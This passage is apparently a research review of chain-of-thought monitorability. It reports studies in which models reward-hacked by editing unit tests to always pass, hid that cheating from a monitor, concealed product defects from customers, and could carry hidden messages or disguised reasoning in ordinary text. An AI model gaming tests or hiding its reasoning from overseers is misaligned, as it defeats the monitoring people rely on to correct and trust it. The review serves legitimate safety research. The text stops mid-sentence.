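| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
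| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Performance in mathematics dropped sharply after training on the readable examples. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Later training recovered much of the loss, but the final model still did worse than R1-Zero on the olympiad and on GPQA. Readability may account for some of that gap, but the table can't show how much because the stages also differed in other ways, including a lot of training on general tasks.

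### Does mixing languages help?

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin et al., 2025) presents evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can lead a model to mix languages in its reasoning. In tests of several models on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not had this training, switched languages in 8.8% of its responses, while QwQ-32B-Preview, which had, switched in 77.4%. In a different model followed through training, mixed-language attempts were correct more often than single-language attempts at the same problems, so the advantage formula would have reinforced the mixing.

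Blocking English words in QwQ's answers to the Chinese problems lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. On fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, however, blocking English raised accuracy. The model apparently tended to switch to English even where it did better in Chinese. When a small classifier predicted which switches would help and steered the model accordingly, accuracy rose by 2.92 points.

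The 5.6-point loss probably overstates how much performance a model must give up to keep its reasoning readable. The loss comes from stopping a model from using English after it had learned to rely on it. A model trained under the restriction could adapt, as DeepSeek's small model largely did. Bilingual readers can also read mixed text without difficulty. Many switches were single terms such as "undefined", which is one token in English and two in Chinese.

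*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mixed languages more on harder tasks, and that the languages in the text mirrored those in the models' internal representations. If that is right, forcing a model to reason in one language could make its reasoning easier to read but make it reflect the computation less directly.

### Gibberish and bad servers

Some reasoning is much stranger than a mixture of two languages. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined several models, including R1. In the main R1 experiment, the model answered 100 GPQA questions three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was. The average illegibility score was 4.30, and 29.4% of the responses scored above 7, many of them complete gibberish.

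In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran this experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. Average illegibility fell to about 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and the share of incorrect ones fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. On the questions with the least legible reasoning in the original run, 78% of answers were wrong with the first host and 48% with the second. The gibberish therefore probably came from a badly configured server. Jose found this convincing and agreed that the evidence did not support some of the paper's conclusions. The grader had also given high illegibility scores to some text that was legible but hard to follow.

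Jose still thought models got some use out of illegible text, and pointed out that it could help a model even if readable text would help more. Removing the illegible parts can show whether the model uses them. But how much performance a model loses by writing readably depends on how well it would do with readable text instead. As evidence on this point, Jose had collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness.

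OpenAI's o3 is a harder case, because its odd phrases, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", seem to come from training. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues that this is drift and not a more efficient code, since an efficient code would hardly repeat the same word. Models in late 2026 fit that view fairly well. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind still describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible, while OpenAI recently published some of its agents' reasoning with plain-language interpretations. If strong models can differ this much, strong performance probably doesn't require unreadable text, though it could still be an advantage.

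### What scrambled text can do

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) directly tested how useful unreadable text is. They trained small models on artificial word problems paired with worked solutions (traces). In these problems, some quantities depend on others, such as the number of organs per manatee and the number of manatees per salt marsh, and each problem needed at most 15 operations. The researchers scrambled the words in the early part of some traces, and the models learned to write scrambled text too.

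| Solutions used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and readable | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 21% of the text scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 29% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Taken from a different problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None (answer only) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

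A partly unreadable solution was much better than none. But the intact text may account for most of that benefit, because the model did worse with fully scrambled solutions than with no solution. Models that wrote solutions to the wrong problem answered 82% correctly, compared with 88% for models that wrote no solution. A small amount of unreadable text did little harm here, but there is no sign that being unreadable was an advantage.

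### Legible to a weaker model

The reader of a chain of thought is often a cheaper, weaker model, which may be unable to follow steps that an expert would find clear. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measure legibility by how much a piece of reasoning helps such a reader. They show a weak model the first x% of the steps in a strong model's correct solution and ask it to finish the problem. If μ(x) is the weak model's accuracy, then

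transfer utility = average of μ(x) over x = 2, 4, 6 … 100

Suppose the solution is cut at only five points, and the weak model scores 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% as it sees more of it. The transfer utility is the average of these scores, 60%. If the strong model skips the useful steps and only the last part reveals the answer, the scores might be 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 100%, for a transfer utility of 36%. Stating the answer at the start would also produce a high score, so the researchers repeated the calculation using only the text before the answer appeared. The rankings stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

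They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models on mathematics, science and logic problems. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for brevity (1 = shortest) | Rank for transfer utility (1 = highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
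| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and repeated itself least, but Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 were also among the most accurate and did very well on transfer utility. Across all the models, transfer utility had only a modest negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39) and a stronger, positive one with length (0.68). A likely explanation is that a capable model can skip steps it can do internally, and a weaker reader then can't fill them in. Training that rewards short reasoning would make this worse.

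Much of the downside of making reasoning legible to a weak reader is the extra computing time. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B. Long, repetitive reasoning may also be harder for people to read, but the study did not include human readers.

Transfer utility is useful to an overseer in mathematics. When a weak model looked for wrong solutions, its warnings were more reliable for models with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted and 0.87 for natural ones. This relationship did not hold for graduate-level science once the researchers accounted for length, presumably because the weak model didn't know enough science to check the facts.

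### Tests with hints

Even reasoning that any reader can follow may leave out what determined the answer. A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model changes its answer to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

disclosure rate = influenced cases that mention the hint ÷ all influenced cases

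In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested how often models mention a hint that influenced their answer. R1 did so 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Anthropic ran similar tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests showed models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it.

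Later studies report very different rates. *CRoS* (2026) used four of Anthropic's hint types and found an average rate of 20.2% for its starting model, ranging from 6.9% to 49.7% by hint type. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open models. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of them, but in most of those cases the final answer left it out. In 11.8%, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. Because the studies used different models and hints, a single rate is weak evidence about models in general. But the second study shows that the final answer can be a much worse guide than the reasoning to what influenced the model.

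Rewarding only correct answers doesn't encourage disclosure. In *CRoS*, this training slightly lowered the average disclosure rate, to 18.8%. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed the hints, even wrong ones, but rarely mentioned them. Following hints improved its score, and the reward didn't depend on whether it disclosed them.

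Making a model's reasoning more faithful need not reduce its accuracy. *CRoS* introduces a reward based on scrambled copies of the model's reasoning, to make the answer depend more on what the model wrote. The paper reports better accuracy, and the share of hint-influenced cases that mentioned the hint also rose, but only to 34.0%.

### Right answers with wrong steps

A program can check whether each step of a solution follows in the artificial problems that Puduppully and colleagues used, which is hard to automate in ordinary language. The program checks that each step uses quantities already defined, takes the prescribed inputs and gets the arithmetic right, and that the last step computes the requested quantity. A solution is valid if it passes every check.

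The researchers applied this check to the model trained only on correct, readable solutions. On problems with 15 operations, the hardest in its training, 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid solutions. This rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23. About half of the invalid solutions at the hardest level tested looked fine on their own, with correct arithmetic and no undefined names. Their errors appeared only when the program compared them with the problem. For example, a step might add the wrong quantity but still give the right result because both quantities happened to equal 21.

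An invalid solution may still be faithful, like the mistaken code analysis described earlier. But as the problems became harder, a correct answer and tidy working became much weaker evidence of sound reasoning, even though nothing in the training rewarded concealment. The models had only 124 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for large models.

### Finding the steps that matter

Someone who understands every sentence of a chain of thought may still not know which ones affected the answer. Du and colleagues measured this by stopping a model before and after each step and having it finish the problem 50 times from each point. The importance of a step is the change it makes:

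importance = P(same final answer, after the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, and the two remarks look equally important in the text. The first, about the problem's setup, changed nothing. The second, about a point's coordinates, led it to find a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

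Only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 0.1. Language models asked to find these steps from the text did poorly, so Du and colleagues trained models specifically for the task. When the final answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked highest really were important, close to the best possible given the noise in the measurements. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were, although 72% was possible. The models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the important step was often the one that stated the answer, which made it easier to find. Most of the tests used a small model. Also, a step that the model would have got right anyway counts as unimportant, even if the solution logically needs it.

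Du and colleagues applied the same measurement to a model's responses to 100 moral dilemmas, given with and without a hint. 58% of the responses without the hint contained at least one important step, compared with only 15% of those with it, because the hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began. A response can therefore mention the hint, and pass the usual hint test, even though none of the reasoning that follows affects the answer.

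## When does rewarding clean-looking reasoning hide behaviour?

DeepSeek's language reward counted words in the right language, regardless of the reasoning's content. A developer may also want to change the content, for example by penalizing a model whenever it writes about cheating. The developer hopes that a model that stops planning to cheat will also stop cheating, but the model could instead learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

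Cheating here means reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task as intended.

### How much the reasoning gives away

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) watched for reward hacking while OpenAI trained its then most advanced reasoning model. The model had to add features to software until the code passed every unit test. Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code works. A weaker model, GPT-4o, checked each attempt for signs of cheating.

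During training, the model found two ways to cheat that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Both leave recognizable traces in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and count how many each of two monitors had caught. One monitor saw only the model's actions and final output, and the other also saw its chain of thought.

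| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Caught overall | Alarms that matched either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, output and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Letting the monitors read the reasoning cut the share of cases they missed from 40% to 5%. Their other alarms could still have been correct, because the monitors were meant to flag any kind of cheating and the text search detected only two kinds. In one case, the model wrote that the tests checked a single function and that a real solution would be hard, then made the function always report success.

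These detection rates apply to two simple and very common hacks. The researchers found few hacks that the monitor missed, but they had not searched for them systematically.

### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks and left it able to edit the tests, against its instructions. A program counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. This time GPT-4o saw only the chain of thought.

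When the reward depended only on passing the tests, the model cheated more as training went on. The cheating was plain in its written reasoning, and halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. In a second run, the model earned the reward only if it passed the tests and the monitor raised no alarm. This model produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical example, the model considered a few sensible fixes and which files to check in its reasoning, then changed a test so that it would always pass. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, meaning cheating that no longer appears in the written reasoning.

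Some invented figures show why the improvement could come first and the concealment later.

| Approach | Passes the tests | Monitor raises an alarm | Earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Open cheating | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Concealed cheating | 90% | 2% | 88% |

Without the monitor, open cheating gets the highest reward. With it, a genuine attempt gets six times the reward of open cheating, so training at first favours honest work. Concealed cheating gets an even higher reward, but training can only reinforce behaviour the model produces, and a model that normally writes down its plans will rarely hide its cheating early on. Once it does, training favours concealed cheating over everything else.

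A developer could instead keep the monitor out of training and use it afterwards to reject suspicious attempts. The researchers simulated this by letting each model try a task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor gave more genuine solutions than the model trained without it, and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, cheating became much more common among its accepted solutions, while the other model's rate stayed low. But by the middle of training, the other model often used up all 32 attempts without producing one that the monitor would accept, a failure that wastes compute but is visible to the developer.

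Stopping the training early would have captured the gains without the concealment. The researchers could have picked the right moment because they had built the loophole and could measure cheating independently of the monitor. A developer who had only the monitor would see fewer alarms both while the model was improving and while it was learning to conceal its cheating, and could not tell which was happening.

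Hiding the cheating was also fairly easy here, because the monitor could not see the edits and changing a test takes little planning. More elaborate cheating might require reasoning that is harder to leave out of the text.

### Rewards that conflict

Other researchers trained against the content of the reasoning and found that it stayed readable and informative. Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, proposed a framework in 2026 to explain the difference. It splits the reward for a chain of thought z and an output o into two parts:

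total reward = R_text(z) + R_output(o)

The text reward affects which words the model writes, while the output reward affects the computation, because the model has to do whatever work leads to a high-scoring output. The next step in the framework is to check whether a text can earn a high text reward and also describe that work accurately.

Suppose a coding task gives 1 point for passing the tests, and cheating through a loophole is the surest way to pass. If the developer deducts a point for any mention of cheating, a model that cheats gets 0 if it mentions the cheating and 1 if it doesn't. The two rewards conflict because no text that describes the cheating can earn full marks.

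If the developer gives a point for reasoning written entirely in capital letters, a model can say in capitals that it is about to edit the tests and still collect both points. It gains nothing by hiding its plan, so in the framework, such rewards are orthogonal. By this definition, DeepSeek's language reward is orthogonal too, since a model can describe any plan in English.

Rewards are aligned when earning the text reward also improves the output. In a mathematics problem, for example, a developer might reward each valid step and penalize each faulty one. The model has to do sound mathematics to score well, and this also makes a correct answer more likely.

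The framework assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent, meaning that the model reasons in ordinary language and writes down the critical steps in solving a hard problem. It predicts when training will stop the model from doing this. It is much less useful when the text was a rationalization from the start, and it mainly concerns computation that the model does in its written reasoning.

The experiments tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, the model followed a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. A length penalty conflicted with this task because it pushed the model to use abbreviations too short for a reader to interpret with confidence. In the other task, the model inserted a backdoor (a hidden weakness) into some code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. The experiments used both ordinary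 reinforcement learning and a version in which the model learns from feedback in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimize.

An earlier study might therefore have found no damage either because its rewards were not in conflict or because the training was too weak to overcome the model's habit of reasoning openly. The second explanation is plausible, but it makes the framework harder to refute, because someone could use it to dismiss almost any case in which conflicting rewards did no harm. A good test would have to state in advance how much training is enough to overcome that habit.

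The framework is also hard to apply in practice. A penalty for mentioning cheating conflicts with the test reward only if cheating can earn a higher test reward. If the tests have no loopholes, a model can reason openly without losing any reward. To classify the rewards correctly, developers would need to know which loopholes the model will find, but they use a monitor largely because they don't know this.

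### When only the output is rewarded

If the text reward is zero, nothing conflicts with the output reward, and the framework gives no reason to expect concealment. The reasoning can become misleading anyway. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained models with seven billion weights on three tasks with deliberate loopholes:

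- In a set of short programming problems, the model saw two of the three tests, so it could write code that passed only those two.
- In a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In a translation task, the model rewrote mathematical statements in the formal language Lean. It earned the reward if the result compiled, even if the result was trivial and had nothing to do with the original.

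On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the output. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that used the loophole. This is probably because these loopholes take almost no thought. A model that is going to answer with a negative number doesn't need its working, so the reward no longer ties the working to the answer.

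Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made matters worse on all three tasks. On the programming problems, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating, much as OpenAI's model had.

Readability scores did not reveal the monitor's loss of accuracy. On the 0 to 4 scales that Emmons and colleagues developed, a judge model rated legibility at 3.95 or higher on every task, with or without pressure from the monitor. Coverage, which should reflect whether the text contains all the steps, was also a poor guide. Under pressure from the monitor, coverage rose from 0.8 to 1.7 on programming problems and from 2.1 to 3.3 on mathematics, while the monitor became less accurate.

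Output rewards can also affect the reasoning because the same weights produce both. A model trained not to mention certain things in its answers may also stop mentioning them in the text before the answer. Baker and colleagues list this among several indirect pressures. Another arises when users choose between two answers after seeing summaries of the reasoning, since they may pick the answer with the more appealing summary. Repairing loopholes may also have an effect if developers repair only the ones that the monitor finds, because any cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal continues to earn rewards. The OpenAI team had repaired loopholes this way and had not yet seen evidence of harm.

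A model can also inherit the effects of older models' training. Anthropic states in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model's early training included transcripts from older models. Those models had learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

The same report disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculated the reward access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much it had changed the models' reasoning but thought it might have affected their ability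 to keep secrets or to reason without showing it in the chain of thought.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, criticized Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). A smaller, separate error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6. The reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that a developer who cannot reliably carry out such a decision will also make mistakes in more dangerous settings. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading chains of thought, so the errors may not be typical of the company's safety work.

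Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error. Someone who inspected the reward code's input for 100 random episodes would have had a chance of

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

of seeing at least one that contained the chain of thought. The smaller error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same inspection would have had less than a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood also suggests an automatic check, which alters the reasoning in a sample of episodes, leaves everything else alone and tests whether the reward changes.

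In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI then built a system to look for this kind of error and found that it had made the same mistake, letting graders see chains of thought during some training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

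OpenAI gave Redwood an early draft of its analysis and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) describes two main pieces of evidence. First, a grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. Second, the models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed roughly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training without the accidental grading and found no difference in the score.

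The review mostly agreed with OpenAI and considered a large, general effect unlikely, judging that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the error. A narrow effect could still have escaped notice. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, about 15 episodes in a million would be involved. (The review's figure is ten times higher because of an arithmetic slip.) Training on this scale uses so many episodes that even this tiny fraction might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, and a general test of monitorability would not detect the change.

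The author estimated a roughly 3% chance that the error had suppressed something of this kind. A monitor would probably still catch such a model planning a harmful action, but developers would lose evidence about the model's goals, which they need to decide how far to trust it and its successors.

OpenAI had also run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one affected more samples than the accidental grading of any released model, and the experiments did not substantially change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounded. Such pressure might still affect rare admissions of bad intent.

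Redwood judged the evidence reasonable if readers assume that OpenAI resolved the open questions honestly, but unconvincing if they suspect it of reporting selectively.

Both reviews suggest that the accidents may not be the main problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that spillover from training on outputs explains more of this difference than the accidents do. If so, a company could prevent every grader from seeing the reasoning and still lose the ability to monitor its models.

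### Should developers train the reasoning at all?

Leading developers generally avoid rewarding the content of chains of thought. Baker and colleagues support this because nobody can reliably tell when such rewards stop improving a model's behaviour and start teaching it to hide misbehaviour. They argue that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as releasing a slightly less capable model or using more computation. Some problems that lead developers to consider training the reasoning can be solved without it. For example, a company that doesn't want users to see dangerous details can show them a summary written by another model and leave the original reasoning alone.

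This advice conflicts with an older idea in AI safety, process supervision, which rewards the steps of a solution as well as the result. Many researchers had favoured it because they expected it to teach models to use methods that people approve of. A penalty from a chain-of-thought monitor is a form of process supervision, and in OpenAI's experiment it made the reasoning less informative.

The opposing view is that developers should train models to be monitorable, because leaving the reasoning alone doesn't protect it from indirect pressure. Anwar and colleagues use mutual information to do this without naming any particular misbehaviour. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output. I(O; Z | X) measures how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

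Suppose an overseer wants to predict some property Y of the output, such as whether the code cheats. The most that the reasoning can add to an ideal monitor's accuracy, beyond what it could predict from the prompt, is limited by

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √( 2 × I(Y; Z | X) )

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, it can add at most 20 percentage points. Information about the whole output splits into two parts:

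I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The reasoning must therefore be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that isn't enough. For example, it might reveal every variable name in a program without showing whether the program cheats.

During training, the model makes several attempts at each prompt. The reward for attempt i compares how likely its output is after its own reasoning with how likely the same output is, on average, after the reasoning from all n attempts:

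reward = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [ ln p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln( average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and almost 0 after the reasoning from each of three other attempts. The average probability across all four is 0.2, so the difference in brackets is ln 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning is so generic that the output is equally likely after all four, the difference is 0. Therefore, plausible reasoning that could precede either an honest solution or a cheat earns little reward.

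Anwar and colleagues first combined this reward with one for avoiding the monitor's alarms. The model unlearned its cheating on the programming task, and cheating never became established on the mathematics task. On the Lean task, cheating became less common but did not disappear.

In a follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used the reward in a separate stage of training, with no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour. They made two changes. The reward concentrates on the less informative attempts, and a constraint limits how much the model can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. The constraint is there because the model itself supplies the probabilities in the formula. A private code that only the model understood would otherwise earn as much as plain English. (Whether models can reason in such codes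 is the subject of the next section.)

They tried it on a model that had learned to cheat on the programming problems and hide it.

| Programming model | Cheats | Solves the problem | Cheating the monitor catches | False alarms on other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After it | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After it, but without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
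| After a reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model increasingly wrote reasoning that led to correct code instead of cheating. The monitor also caught more of the remaining cheating, although it still missed over 60%. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement, because the last model in the table wrote about as much as the one in the second row.

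A second model had learned to conceal product defects from customers after training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor noticed. This model had never been rewarded based on its reasoning. The extra training reduced denials of a defect from 55.6% of cases to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

The method also restored some of the monitorability lost when training rewards short reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24%. The original loss was small, since training for short reasoning had lowered the monitorability score on the science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

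The researchers also applied it to a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether the answer would be safe. Balanced accuracy, which averages the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64% to 75% on one set of requests and by about five points on two others. A reward for longer reasoning lowered balanced accuracy on all three sets.

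These results show that training can reward a model based on its reasoning without encouraging concealment. In the DeepMind framework's terms, the mutual-information reward should rarely conflict with the output reward, because a model that cheats can earn more by making the cheating predictable from its text. But a company that adopted the method could no longer follow the simple rule that no reward may depend on the reasoning, and would have to judge which rewards are safe. The accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that even the simple rule is hard to follow.

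A model might also game the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by telling a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of chains of thought containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% to 55%. A judge found an explicit attempt to exploit the reward in only about 1%, and the researchers concluded that current models do not seem to game it. The rise in copying suggests more caution than that, although deleting copied answers hardly changed how monitorable the reasoning was in the follow-up study. Neither study established whether the gains would survive prolonged further training or a capable model's deliberate attempts to evade its monitor.

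## Can a model hide its reasoning inside innocent text?

When training pushes a model to leave something out of its reasoning, the model may learn to do without writing it, or it may go on writing it in disguise. Disguise would be worse for an overseer, because the text would look ordinary while the model used it to work on something else. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, call this steganographic reasoning. (Steganography means hiding information so that nobody suspects it is there.) They distinguish it from three other problems. Suppose a user asks a model to plan a week of meals:

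| | What the reader sees | What the reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful explanation | Sensible reasons for the choice of meals | The real reason, which isn't in the text in any form |
| Hidden message | An ordinary meal plan | A fact the model already had, placed there for someone else to recover |
| Encoded reasoning | Obvious gibberish | The model's working, which it reads back and continues |
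| Steganographic reasoning | An ordinary meal plan | Working on a different problem, which the model reads back and continues |

Researchers use the terms "encoded reasoning" and "steganography" inconsistently. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) uses "encoded reasoning" to mean disguised reasoning, while *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats the term as a synonym for "steganographic reasoning". A finding about steganography may therefore concern hidden messages, open gibberish or disguised reasoning.

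### Why disguised working is the hardest case

A model produces each token in a forward pass, a single run through its layers, which allows only a limited number of consecutive steps. For longer computations, it needs its text as working memory. Roger and Greenblatt estimate that a model can take roughly as many hidden consecutive steps as it has layers, or up to that number multiplied by the number of tokens if it uses steganography to hide its reasoning in the text. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens could then take up to 100,000 hidden steps instead of about 100.

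An overseer can use this limit without trusting the text. If a model's reasoning about a software bug contains nothing about copying the model to another server, the model can't have used that text to work out a long plan for doing so.

An unfaithful explanation doesn't undermine this inference, because the missing reason had to be simple enough to compute inside the network. A hidden message can help models collude, but it doesn't by itself increase how much the sender can compute. Encoded reasoning does allow long computations, but the overseer can see that some of the text is unreadable and investigate. Only steganographic reasoning allows a long computation about a topic that seems to be absent from the text.

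Anthropic relies on a version of this inference in its risk report on Mythos Preview, although it has little confidence that any leading model's reasoning text is complete. According to the report, the model can benefit slightly from meaningless filler tokens because it can do some calculations in parallel while processing them. Those calculations can hardly build on one another from token to token, but some harmful behaviour, such as subtly underperforming on a test, may need little step-by-step reasoning.

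### How much can ordinary text carry?

The standard illustration of steganography, which *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) retells, involves two prisoners who exchange letters that a warden reads. They have to pass on a secret without arousing suspicion. The cryptographer Christian Cachin gave a measure of their success in 1998. Let C(x) be the probability of a text x in ordinary letters and S(x) its probability in letters that carry a secret. In the form that *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives, a method is ε-secure if

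KL(C, S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [ C(x) / S(x) ] < ε

If the divergence is zero, no statistical test can help the warden tell the two kinds of letter apart.

A secret can fit into ordinary text because writers make many choices that hardly affect the meaning. Suppose each of the 40 sentences in a letter has two equally common wordings. If the prisoners agree which wording means 0 and which means 1, the letter can carry 40 bits, enough to pick out one of about 1.1 trillion messages. If the message's bits look random, each wording still appears half the time and the divergence is zero.

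The capacity falls when one wording is more common. If ordinary writers use the first wording 90% of the time, a prisoner who uses each equally often adds 0.53 bits of divergence per sentence, or about 21 bits over the letter, which a warden who knew the usual habits would probably notice. To stay undetectable, the prisoner has to use the rare wording only one time in ten. The most each sentence can then carry is the entropy of the choice:

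−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

This leaves about 19 bits for the whole letter. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that perfectly secure methods can approach this limit for some kinds of text source. Roger and Greenblatt found that answers by Llama 2, an early open model, contained an average of 783 bits of entropy in about 1,270 characters. A model therefore probably has enough room to hide information in its answers.

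Cachin's measure is hard to apply to a model's reasoning because it requires knowing the distribution of innocent text. Anwar and colleagues point out that to collect innocent chains of thought, the overseer must already know which ones hide something, which is what the overseer is trying to find out. Oddness doesn't reliably indicate hidden information either, because strange text may be harmless and text that hides information well may look normal.

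They suggest comparing how useful the text is to different readers. A suspected model answers questions with and without the text, and so does a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know any code. Then

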